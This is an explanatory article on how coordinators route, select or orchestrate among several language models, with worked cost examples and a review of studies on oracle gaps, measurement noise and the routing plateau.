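# How coordinators choose among several language models, and how reliable the choice is

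## What does a coordinator decide, and when?

A coordinator is the part of an AI system that decides which of several language models works on a request, or which model's answer the user receives. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and many products and research systems now use more than one behind a single interface. The coordinator can be a fixed rule ("report the most common answer"), a small statistical classifier, or another language model.

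A coordinator chooses among agents. An agent is a language model with instructions, and often tools such as web search or a calculator, that produces an answer or carries out a step of a task. One model can supply several agents, each with its own instructions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition under which a single model that rereads and corrects its own work is still one agent. The agents or models a coordinator can choose from are its pool.

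Coordinators differ most in when they decide. A router picks a model before seeing any answer. A selector picks among answers agents have already produced. It may rely on a judge, a language model that rates or ranks other models' answers. An orchestrator splits a task into steps and assigns each step to an agent, so it decides repeatedly as the work goes on. In their survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) also ask what information each system uses and how it computes the decision. The method can range from a simple threshold to a policy learned by trial and error.

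### One request, three designs

Suppose a user pastes in pages from a company's annual report and asks whether its debt grew faster than its revenue last year. The right answer is yes, but an agent that overlooks a footnote restating one of the older figures will answer no. The pool holds three agents.

A router has only the text of the question and whatever its designers recorded beforehand about the models, such as price and past accuracy. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general scheme in which the router scores each model by its estimated chance of answering the question correctly, sometimes subtracts a penalty for cost, and picks the model with the highest score. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule for a pool of one strong and one weak model. Its router estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat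 the weak one's, and calls the strong model only if that probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.45, the debt question goes to the weak model. Raising the threshold sends more questions to the weak model, which saves money but risks worse answers.

Either way, the operator pays for one answer and for running the router, and doesn't find out what the other agents would have answered. The router's cost can be tiny. In *Hybrid LLM*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) used a small text encoder that processes the question in a single pass, and they treated its cost as negligible beside that of the large model.

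A selector sends the question to all three agents and decides after they answer. Suppose they answer no, no and yes. The selector then has the answers, the number of agents that gave each one, the agents' reasoning and any confidence they stated. A majority vote uses only the counts and reports "no". A judge that compares the reasoning might or might not favour the lone "yes", which mentions the footnote.

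An orchestrator could assign the debt figures to one agent, the revenue figures to another and the comparison of growth rates to a third. At each decision it has the original question and every result so far, and it can have a step redone. Kim and colleagues list what someone has to settle in advance: how the orchestrator combines the agents' outputs, whether it may override an agent, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when it stops. They also show that with *n* agents, up to *k* reasoning cycles per agent and *r* rounds, the number of model calls grows as *r* × *n* × *k* for the agents plus about *r* for the orchestrator. Three agents, four cycles per agent and two rounds make roughly 26 calls.

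Developers bill by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the announcement of one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, gives a price of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. If every agent ran on that model, and every call took in 2,000 tokens and produced 1,000, the debt question would cost about this much:

| Design | Model calls | Cost |
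|---|---|---|
| Router | 1 | $0.06 |
| Selector, majority vote | 3 | $0.17 |
| Selector, with a judge that writes 100 tokens | 4 | $0.21 |
| Orchestrator, two rounds | up to about 26 | $1.46 |

A cascade decides later than a router but earlier than a selector. It calls a cheap model, scores the answer, and calls a more expensive model only if the score is too low. Unlike a router, it can look at an answer before deciding, but that answer costs money even when it is discarded. If the cheap model costs 1 unit per call and the expensive one 20, and the cascade accepts the cheap answer 70% of the time, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units per query. A router that sent the same 30% of queries to the expensive model would average 6.7 units.

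Real systems mix these designs. The router in *Router-R1* (2025) is itself a language model that alternates between its own reasoning and calls to other models over several rounds, so it is effectively an orchestrator. *Towards Generalized Routing* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a coordinator that looks for a suitable specialised agent and falls back on a plain model if there is none. Other methods blend several models' outputs word by word as the models generate them. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts these methods in a separate category, between choosing before the models answer and choosing after.

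### Why keep several models at all

The usual reason to use a coordinator is to save money. In June 2024, Ong and colleagues noted that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus cost more than 50 times as much as the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Models still differ widely in price, though they can differ very little in quality. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, ran 26 models on a broad mix of tasks and found that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 percentage points less accurate than Anthropic's Opus 5 and cost 96% less. Such a small gap in accuracy makes the cheaper model attractive, but it also leaves a coordinator little to gain by choosing well between the two.

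People also hope that models have different strengths. Moslem and Kelleher write that a well-designed routing system can use specialised abilities to outperform even the most powerful single model. Wang and colleagues looked for such specialisation and found little. They fitted a statistical model in which each language model has one overall ability and each question has one difficulty, then added up to eight dimensions for specialised abilities. The prediction error (negative log-likelihood) fell only from 0.27 to 0.24, even though they fitted the extra dimensions on the same questions they used for testing. They allow that specialisation can still matter among frontier models and in older, more mixed pools, so the disagreement is partly about which models are in the pool.

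A coordinator may also consult several agents to catch mistakes, since disagreement between their answers is at least a warning. This helps less when the agents make the same mistakes. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) put 2,450 hard medical questions to DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Preview), three times each. A single answer per question was right 39.88% of the time, while a vote among five was right 41.06% of the time and used 4.96 times as many tokens. The gain was small for the extra tokens used, but the set-up probably limited it because all five agents ran on one model at temperature 0, a setting that favours the model's most likely output and leaves the answers little room to differ.

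### Where the field came from

Before language models, engineers used cascades with classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied the idea to commercial language models, when input to OpenAI's GPT-4 cost 150 times as much as input to the small model GPT-J. In the main case study, the system had to tell from a news headline which way the gold price was moving. It sent each headline to GPT-J first and kept the answer if a small scoring model rated it above 0.96. Otherwise it tried another cheap model, J1-Large, with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 only if that answer also scored too low. This cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 percentage points more accurate. The gain in accuracy was possible because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 wrong on about 6% of all headlines. There were only four possible answers, so some of that 6% may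 have been luck.

To save calls and time, the routers of 2024 chose a model without first getting a trial answer. Hybrid LLM, in April, became known for making 40% fewer calls to the large model with no drop in quality. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that this result came from one closely matched pair, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2; with Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5-turbo, the same reduction lowered quality by 2.9%. RouteLLM, in June, was trained on about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. It cut costs by more than half on some tests with GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B.

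Methods for selecting among answers developed separately. Ji and colleagues trace them to early work showing that independent sampling followed by a vote can improve reasoning, and to experiments by Du and others in which copies of a model exchanged arguments, now known as multi-agent debate. The models in all this early work are far behind those of late 2026, and the savings depended on prices at the time. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reports that later benchmark work found several elaborate routers do not consistently beat simple baselines.

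### Four measures

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The invented results below show how three agents, and a majority vote among them, do on ten questions. When two or more agents get the same question wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| Questions | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | right | right |
| 6 and 7 | right | right | wrong | right |
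| 8 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Agent A has an accuracy of 80%, agent B 70% and agent C 60%. The vote scores 70%.

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. The vote's 70% is 10 percentage points below agent A's 80%, but 12.5% lower in relative terms. Studies use both measures, and the relative figure can look much larger. Kim and colleagues report a relative gain of 80.8% for orchestrated agents on a test of financial analysis, where the success rate rose 28.2 percentage points, from 34.9% to 63.1%.

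The best fixed model is the single model in the pool with the highest average accuracy, used for every request. Here it is agent A, which beats the vote with a third of the calls. Any coordinator that costs more than its best fixed model should be compared with that model. Careful researchers pick the best fixed model on separate questions, because picking it on the test questions gives it the benefit of hindsight.

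AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.4. The right answer has the higher score in three of the four right–wrong pairs, all except 0.7 and 0.8, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, so a good AUROC does not imply good calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

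An AUROC computed across a whole test compares answers to different questions, so an agent can score well by stating high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones. If the other agents do the same, their confidence scores on the debt question will be nearly equal and will not help a selector choose among them. Ji and colleagues avoid this by comparing only answers from the same pool (rank AUC), and Lu and colleagues compare only models facing the same question (concordance). Even a judge that does well on these measures may often fail to rank the right answer first. If a judge prefers the right answer to a wrong one in 80% of pairs, and the comparisons are independent, a right answer would beat seven wrong ones only 21% of the time.

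### Missing answers and lost answers

A coordinator can report a wrong answer for two reasons. The right answer is missing if no agent gave it, as on question 10 in the table. It is lost if an agent gave it but the coordinator reported something else. This happened in the votes on questions 8 and 9, where one agent was right, and on the debt question, where the agents answered no, no and yes. An oracle, an imaginary coordinator that picks a right answer whenever any agent gives one, would score 90% on the ten questions, and no rule for choosing among these answers could do better. A better coordinator can recover lost answers, but missing answers require stronger agents, different agents or more attempts.

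Ji and colleagues measured both on their medical questions. Systems with several agents reported the right answer in 41% to 42% of cases. The share of cases in which at least one agent's first answer was right was 13.13 to 14.38 percentage points higher. That leaves roughly 45% of cases in which no first answer was right, about three times as many as those in which the system lost a right answer. Right answers were often lost when a wrong one was more popular. When the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right, a committee of agents that read one another's answers before a judge decided reported the most common answer 73.25% of the time.

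Some of those losses may have been unavoidable. The questions were multiple-choice, and any answer that matched the key counted as right, so an agent could guess the correct letter without giving the judge a sound argument to recognise.

With a router, telling a missing answer from a lost one takes an experiment, because the models it didn't choose never answered. Researchers run every model in the pool on every test question and count an answer as lost if the chosen model failed where another succeeded. With an orchestrator, the right answer can go missing or be lost at any step. If the agent that extracts the debt figures overlooks the footnote, the right figure is missing from then on, and correct arithmetic later cannot recover it. If the agent reports the restated figure but the final summary uses the old one, the right figure is lost. Guo and colleagues warn that one wrong choice of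 agent can lead to further unsuitable calls later in the workflow.

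## How much could a perfect coordinator gain?

The oracle gap is the most a coordinator can gain by choosing among a pool's answers. It equals the oracle's accuracy minus the best fixed model's accuracy. In the ten-question example, the oracle scored 90% and agent A scored 80%, so the gap was 10 percentage points.

The gap between the oracle and the best fixed model always equals the share of questions that the best fixed model gets wrong and another model gets right. On every other question the two score the same, because either the best fixed model is right, and so is the oracle, or every model is wrong and both fail. In the example, the whole gap comes from question 9.

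Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, expresses the same gap as the share of questions the best model gets wrong minus the share every model gets wrong. The second share limits how much any router, vote or cascade can gain, but it doesn't limit a coordinator that writes a new answer from several drafts. The idea of such a limit is older than language models, and Chen credits it to earlier research on combining classifiers.

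Developers often measure how strongly pairs of models err together and take a low figure as a sign that combining them will pay. Chen proves that pairwise figures can't settle the matter once a pool has three or more models. A small invented case shows why:

| Question | Wrong in pool 1 | Wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

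In both pools, each model misses two questions, and each pair of models has one missed question in common. Yet the oracle scores 100% in pool 1 and 75% in pool 2.

Chen also measured the gap for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of four older tests, Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% and the oracle scored 96.7%, a gap of 4.4 points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85.0% and the oracle scored 97.0%, a gap of 12.0 points.

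### The ladder from best model to oracle

A router must choose before any model has answered. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) therefore adds a benchmark between the best fixed model and the oracle, which is the best router possible using only the information available beforehand. For each question, this ideal router uses that information to calculate each model's chance of being right, then picks the model with the highest chance. It can't do worse than the best fixed model, since it could always pick that model, and it can't beat the oracle. A trained router may do worse than this ideal router, or even worse than the best fixed model.

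Suppose model A is right on 70 of 100 questions and model B on 60, and at least one of them is right on 88. The oracle gap is 18 points. Sixty of the questions are about maths and 40 about law, and the answers break down like this:

| | Maths | Law | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 26 | 16 | 42 |
| Only A right | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Only B right | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Neither right | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A gets 50 maths questions and 20 law questions right, while B gets 32 and 28. A router given only the subject should send maths to A and law to B, which scores 50 + 28 = 78. The alternatives score 70 (always A), 60 (always B) and 52 (maths to B, law to A), so 78 is the highest score possible with this information. It gains 8 of the possible 18 points over always choosing A. Sending law to B gains 12 questions that A would have missed but loses 4 that A would have got right. The router also misses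 the 6 maths questions that only B can answer. Recovering those 10 questions would require information that distinguishes them from other questions on the same subject.

There may be no way to predict which model will answer a question correctly. If two models answer true-or-false questions by tossing a coin, each scores 50% on average and the oracle scores 75%, because at least one coin lands right three times in four. No router can recover any of that 25-point gap. At the other extreme, if A knew all the maths and none of the law, and B the reverse, a router could close the gap completely by looking only at the subject of each question. An oracle gap shows that the pool produced right answers which the best model missed, but not whether anyone could have predicted which model would give them.

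A failed router doesn't settle that question either. As Shihab and colleagues point out, it shows only what one method learned from one set of training data, and another method might find a pattern it missed. For a simple label such as subject, researchers can estimate the middle rung by counting each model's right answers within each subject. They can't do this for the full text of a question, because nearly every text occurs only once.

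Chen's experiments show that a plausible router may recover little of the possible gain. One router, GPT-5-mini, was given each question from the older tests and a summary of every model's strengths. It always chose the best fixed model, so it recovered none of the 4.4 points. Three trained routers performed about as well as the best fixed model.

### Eight small models on four tests

Shihab and colleagues measured the ladder with eight small models: TinyLlama 1.1B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B and 3B), Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral 7B. Each model answered 200 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and 300 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text) and MMLU (57 academic subjects). Each router saw only the question and then called one model.

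| Test | Best fixed model | Oracle | Gap (points) | Valid 95% interval | Best router's gain | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 | 1.6 to 18.1 | 1.4 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 | 16.2 to 39.3 | 2.6 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 | 4.1 to 35.6 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 | 18.1 to 42.6 | 2.3 | 7.6% |

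The gaps of 9.7 to 30.7 points that the study describes as certified are its best estimates. The intervals certify only that the true gaps exceed 1.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 18.1 on MMLU, with the lower bounds for the other two tests in between.

The intervals are so wide because the researchers picked the best fixed model using the same questions they used to measure the gap. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, assumes that they chose the model beforehand. But when a model scores highest on a test, part of its lead is usually due to luck. If eight models each had a true accuracy of 60%, and their results were independent, the top score on 300 questions would average about 64%. A different model might well come first on another 300 questions, and the usual interval doesn't account for that.

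This luck inflates the best fixed model's measured score, so on average it makes the gap look too small. The usual interval can still miss the true gap more often than it should. Shihab and colleagues compute nine intervals, one for the oracle and one for each model, wide enough that all nine contain their true values at the same time at least 95% of the time. The lower limit of the gap is the lower end of the oracle's interval minus the highest upper end of any model's interval. On MMLU, the usual method would have given a range of 25.5 to 36.2 points, less than half as wide as theirs.

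A simpler remedy is to choose the model on half the questions and measure the gap on the other half. In a pilot with four models, this split showed a gap above zero on all three tests, while the nine-interval method (with five intervals in that case) did so only on HellaSwag. However, the split measures the gap from the chosen model, which may not be the true best.

The recovered shares are based on very few questions. The best router, a small text encoder trained to predict each model's chance of success, answered only a few more questions correctly than the best fixed model: 4 on ARC-Challenge, 8 on HellaSwag, 3 on GSM8K and 7 on MMLU. Shihab and colleagues calculated an interval for the best of eleven policies (the eight fixed models and three routers). The lower limit was zero on every test and the upper limits ran from 12.2 to 20.9 points, so the data are consistent with no gain but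 don't rule out a useful router. Larger tests would narrow this range, and stronger models could have quite different gaps.

### Luck in the measured ceiling

Most deployed models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. An oracle that marks one answer per model counts a question as solved if any model gets it right, even by luck. Teng-Ruei Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If their answers are independent, at least one is right 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But picking one model in advance gives a correct answer only 10% of the time, even when all ten chances are known exactly.

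Chen separated the two quantities using 30 stored answers per question from each of 11 open models, including Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. The middle column below shows the accuracy of a coordinator that knows each model's success rate on each question and picks the model with the highest rate before that model answers.

| Test | Best fixed model | Best choice in advance | Any model right |
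|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| MATH-500 | 82.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% |

The last step, from the best choice made in advance to counting a question as correct if any model answers it correctly, adds 0.37 points on GSM8K, 3.54 on MATH-500 and 5.10 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. No router that calls one model once can gain these points. They make up about 41% of the oracle gap on MATH-500 but 12% to 14% on the other two tests. The figures assume independent draws and depend on the program that reads the answers. Across three programs, the GPQA-Diamond figure ranges from 5.10 to 6.63 points.

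Even the 32 points that remain on GPQA-Diamond may come in large part from luck. The questions have four options, so a guess is right 25% of the time, and ten of the eleven models averaged between 13% and 38%. The models ran at temperature 0.2, which allows little randomness. A model that can't solve a question may therefore give the same letter in nearly all 30 draws. If that letter happens to be right, the model looks reliable on that question.

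Guessing alone can produce a high ceiling with only a few models. If eight models guess independently among four options, at least one is right 90% of the time. Shihab and colleagues' oracle scored 91.3% on MMLU with eight models. Most of those models scored well above chance, so guessing can't explain the whole score, but it probably accounts for some of the 30.7-point gap. Their intervals account for the limited number of questions but not for lucky guesses.

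When Josef Chen gave models the GPQA-Diamond questions in multiple-choice form, almost every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers without seeing the options, the share of questions that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%. A panel of five judge models marked the written answers, so marking errors may explain part of the increase.

### Truncated answers and faulty judges

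The measured ceiling also depends on how researchers collect and mark the answers. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on 51,689 questions from six tests. One of the four models also judged the answers, giving each 0, 1 or 2 marks. No model got full marks on 17.0% of the questions, which would put the oracle at 83.0%.

Part of that shortfall came from the set-up. A limit of 256 tokens cut off 65% of the answers on MMLU, and a limit of 512 cut off 57% on MedQA, a test based on medical exams. On MMLU, between 5.4% and 12.4% of answers, depending on the model, contained no option letter that the marking program could find. Truncation can also make two models that could both answer a question correctly appear to differ in knowledge, if the wordier one runs out of tokens first. A router might learn to prefer the terser model,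 but raising the limit would fix the problem more directly.

The judge made mistakes in both directions. On MMLU it gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers, while 82.1% of the answers with a readable letter matched the answer key. On MedQA it gave full marks to 88.8%, but only 83.3% matched. Garg and Sagtani suggest that the judge gave marks for confident, well-organised medical prose even when it ended in the wrong letter.

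These mistakes change the apparent gain from sending questions to the largest model instead of the smallest. On MMLU the gain was 15.9 points according to the judge and 28.9 according to the answer key. On MedQA it was 50.7 according to the judge and 40.4 according to the key. Garg and Sagtani conclude that published estimates of how much routing could gain are substantially inflated, but on MMLU their own judge made the possible gain look much too small. The answer-key figures are also flawed because they leave out answers without a readable letter, and the smallest model produced the most of these.

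A lenient judge can inflate an oracle's score much more than a single model's, because the oracle needs only one model to pass. Suppose a judge passes each wrong answer with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. When all eight models in a pool are wrong, the chance that at least one of them passes is 34% (1 − 0.95⁸).

A perfect coordinator's gain also depends on which models are in the pool. DeepSeek-V3 attempted 1,155 of the questions that no Gemma model had solved, and it solved 46.7% of those from MMLU and 36.2% of those from MedQA.

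### How much of the gap survives repeated sampling

Two studies with larger models suggest that random draws explain only part of the gap. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times on every question in 16 tests. They found that picking the model with the best observed average on each question inflates the oracle's accuracy by up to 8.7%. After they corrected for this, the oracle still beat the best single model on all 16 tests. The gap averaged 6.4 points (88.8% versus 82.4%) and ranged from 0.7 points on TruthfulQA to 15.9 on a test of medical calculations.

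The correction is itself uncertain. One of the paper's two methods extrapolates from the number of answers per question, and by the paper's own analysis, its basic formula needs about 50 answers per question, but the study had ten. The other method fits a statistical model of question difficulty and model ability, so its result depends on the form chosen for that model. Most of the team work at Martian, a company that sells model routing. The paper also reports that choosing among several answers from each model would remove 82% of the best single model's errors, but that figure assumes a judge that never errs and costs nothing.

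The second check is in the routing plateau study, where Lu and colleagues compared 21 routers and found that the leading ones scored almost the same. They collected ten answers from each of nine models, among them DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-235B, on 5,000 test questions. When they counted a model as right on a question only if most of its ten answers were right, the oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%. The gap between the oracle and their best router, which had scored 68.4%, shrank from 14.3 to 13.3 points, so about 93% of it remained.

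That is good evidence that one-off luck is not the main cause of the gap. The comparison is inexact, though, because Lu and colleagues kept the router's score from single-answer marking instead of marking it again by majority. Majority marking also treats a model that is right six times in ten as always right, and one that is right four times in ten as always wrong. The resulting 81.7% is therefore not what Teng-Ruei Chen calculates, which is the accuracy of the best choice that could be made in advance.

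Repeated sampling also doesn't remove errors that recur in every sample, such as a guess the model always makes or a right answer the marking program always rejects. About two thirds of the 5,000 questions test reading comprehension or general question answering, and the program marks many of these by comparing the answer's words with a reference, so a right answer in unexpected words can lose marks in all ten samples. The gap between the oracle and the best router was 15.6 points on these questions and 6.5 on maths, where the program can check whether two answers are equivalent. Differences in wording may explain part of that contrast.

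## How well can a router predict which model will be right?

Since 2023, researchers have published many methods for predicting, from the question alone, which model will answer it correctly. The better methods score almost the same when compared on equal terms.

### From a question to a choice

Most routers work in four steps. An encoder, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write any, turns the question into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in which similar texts get similar lists. A predictor uses the vector to estimate each model's chance of being right. The router then subtracts a penalty for cost and picks the model with the highest result. Lu and colleagues write the score as

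U = (1 − λ)p − λc

where p is the estimated chance of a right answer and c is the model's cost as a share of the most expensive model's cost on the same question. The operator sets λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. At 0 only accuracy counts, and at 1 only cost does.

Suppose that, for the earlier question about the company's debt, the router looks up the 20 most similar questions in its training records and finds that model A answered 17 correctly, model B 16 and model C 12.

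| Model | p | c | U at λ = 0 | U at λ = 0.2 | U at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.850 | 0.480 | −0.075 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.590 | 0.275 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.600 | 0.476 | 0.290 |

The router picks A at λ = 0, B at 0.2 and C at 0.5. A leads B by only one question out of 20, and any λ above about 0.06 puts B ahead.

This example uses nearest neighbours, the simplest way to estimate p. A similar method sorts the training questions into clusters beforehand and sends each new question to the model that did best in its cluster. Learned classifiers replace the lookup with a small neural network trained on the vectors and on records of which models were right. Pairwise-ranking routers learn from comparisons between two models on the same question, much as chess ratings come from the results of games. They rank the models instead of estimating each one's chance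 of being right.

Latent-factor routers describe each model by a short list of hidden abilities and each question by a matching list of demands, then calculate the model's chance of success from how well the two fit. Cascades such as FrugalGPT use more information, because they run a cheap model first and use its answer as well as the question to decide whether to call another model.

### Twenty-one routers, nearly one score

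A paper that introduces a new router usually reports that the router beat a few others, on models and tests that its authors chose. In June 2026 Lu and colleagues tested 21 methods on the same five benchmarks, with the same training and test questions and up to six encoders for each method. The pools ranged from 9 to 112 models. The table gives the accuracy at λ = 0 of the five best methods and the two with the lowest averages.

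| Router | Average of five benchmarks | RouterBench (11 models) | EmbedLLM (112 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooter | 77.01% | 80.38% | 67.51% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.95% | 80.39% | 67.16% |
| Elo | 76.93% | 80.36% | 67.02% |
| Avengers-Pro | 76.79% | 80.34% | 66.66% |
| EquiRouter | 76.79% | 80.36% | 67.08% |
| IRT-Router | 72.37% | 77.49% | 52.06% |
| Hybrid LLM | 66.12% | 71.67% | 46.87% |

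The top five routers differ by 0.22 points on average, and none of the pairs tested had a statistically significant difference. Nearest neighbours came first or second on four benchmarks and missed second place on the fifth by 0.02 points. Adding a cost penalty didn't separate the leaders either.

Lu and colleagues call this the routing plateau. Many methods reach this ceiling, but a router can still do much worse. LinUCB, a method first used to recommend news articles, scored 80.31% on RouterBench with one encoder and 55.80% with another.

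The best combinations of method and encoder scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, depending on the benchmark, and some barely improved on using a single model. On RouterBench, two quite different methods scored exactly 80.27% with several encoders, which probably means they sent every question to the same model. If so, the best router's average of 80.39% was only about a tenth of a point better than always using that model. On Nine-by-30k, the nine-model benchmark that Lu and colleagues built, the same two methods repeatedly scored 67.34%, about one point below the best router.

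### Knowing the models but not the question

Lu and colleagues propose that routers learn which models are good on average, but little about which one will be right on a particular question. A nearest-neighbour method can learn these averages as well as any neural network can, which would explain why more complex routers do little better.

Their main evidence comes from hard questions, which only a few models answer correctly (at most three in a pool of nine, or 30% of a larger pool). These questions make up 8.5% to 43.2% of each benchmark but account for 53.3% to 80.7% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. When at least one model had the right answer, the routers were 5.3 to 12.1 times as likely to miss it on hard questions as on easy ones.

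Any router would show some of that contrast. When eight of nine models can answer a question, almost any choice will be right, so even a router that picked at random would lose most of its points on hard questions. The routers' choices are better evidence of what they have learned. They picked the strongest models about as often on hard questions as on the whole test, although the right answers to hard questions were spread much more evenly across the pool. On Nine-by-30k's hard questions, nearest neighbours chose a right model 34% of the time. A random pick would succeed 11% to 33% of the time, depending on whether one, two or three of the nine models were right.

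Lu and colleagues also tested routers on pairs of models where one had answered a question correctly and the other had not. The nearest-neighbour method ranked the correct model higher in 66.5% to 88.7% of pairs, depending on the benchmark, and no trained router beat it by more than 0.6 percentage points. Guessing would give 50%, but a router that used only each model's average accuracy would also beat guessing, so these percentages overstate how well routers distinguish between questions.

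Some pairs of leading routers chose different models for up to 70% of questions, yet the typical difference in accuracy was about half a percentage point or less. In most disagreements, both chosen models were right or both were wrong. Exactly one was right in roughly 10% to 23% of disagreements, and in those cases the two routers picked the right model about equally often.

Poor training could also produce a plateau, so Lu and colleagues tried to get past it by improving the training. They raised the number of training questions from 23,027 to 302,371, tripled the size of the encoder, and fine-tuned the encoder for routing instead of using it unchanged. The table shows the average gain for eight routers.

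| Change | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Larger encoder | 0.13 |
| More training questions | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.42 |
| More questions and fine-tuning | 1.19 |
| All three | 1.24 |

With all three changes, the eight routers averaged 69.38%, still 13.27 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours also scored 69.38% with the extra questions and the larger encoder but no fine-tuning.

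Using 13 times as much data added only half a point, which suggests that more data alone will not close the 13-point gap. A better method still might, but the experiment makes that less likely, because the fine-tuned routers could use any information in the text that helped.

Noisy training labels may also limit routers, since a model's single answer to a question can be right or wrong partly by chance. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes the problem to this noise and trains a router on each model's success rate over a cluster of similar questions. It reports clearly better results than rival routers on tests of maths, coding and reasoning. The repeated sampling by Lu and colleagues doesn't rule out this explanation, since they recalculated the oracle but didn't retrain the routers on the cleaner labels. However, averaging over a cluster also removes whatever distinguishes one question from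 its neighbours. Any gain would therefore come from better estimates of average performance, and the router would still have trouble with a question on which the usual best model fails.

### How much of the gap is the type of task?

Even if routers mostly learn averages, they may learn a separate average for each kind of task. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with one pool of 20 small models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and another of 13 flagship models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The scores below are averages that weight every test equally.

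| | Small models, 15 tests | Flagship models, 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79% | 53.45% |
| Best fixed model | 68.01% (Qwen3-8B) | 65.96% (GPT-5) |
| Best router | 71.94% (Avengers) | 68.58% (Avengers-Pro) |
| Best model for each test | 73.10% | 69.16% |
| Oracle | 91.64% | 85.66% |

The two best routers beat the best fixed model by 3.9 and 2.6 points, or 17% and 13% of the oracle gap. Both sort questions into 64 clusters and involve no neural-network training of their own. Avengers-Pro could match GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost.

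The fourth row is the score of a lookup table that sends each question to the model that did best on the test the question came from. The best routers came within 1.2 points of that score in one pool and 0.6 in the other. They behave much as if they sorted questions by type, such as maths or coding, and sent each to the model that usually does best on that type. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, Avengers picked a correct model 24.6% of the time. That is better than a random pick, which would succeed at most 15% of the time, but Avengers still picked a wrong model for most of those questions.

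RouterDC, a trained router, did even worse, scoring 61.33% with the small models, 6.7 points below using Qwen3-8B alone. Scores on ArenaHard, one of the flagship tests, may not be comparable with each other. On almost every other test, the low-cost setting of GraphRouter, another trained router, matched the cheap model Qwen3-235B in score and cost, so it was evidently sending nearly every query to that model. On ArenaHard it again cost the same but scored 85.07%, against 74.20% for Qwen3-235B, which suggests that the two were scored differently.

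Comparisons like these require routers to choose from the same pool of models. RouterArena, a 2025 benchmark, scores complete routing systems on 8,400 questions, but as Li and colleagues point out, each system brings its own models. A high score may therefore come from better models rather than better choices. RouterArena also doesn't publish how each model answered each question, so researchers can't use it to train a new router or calculate an oracle gap.

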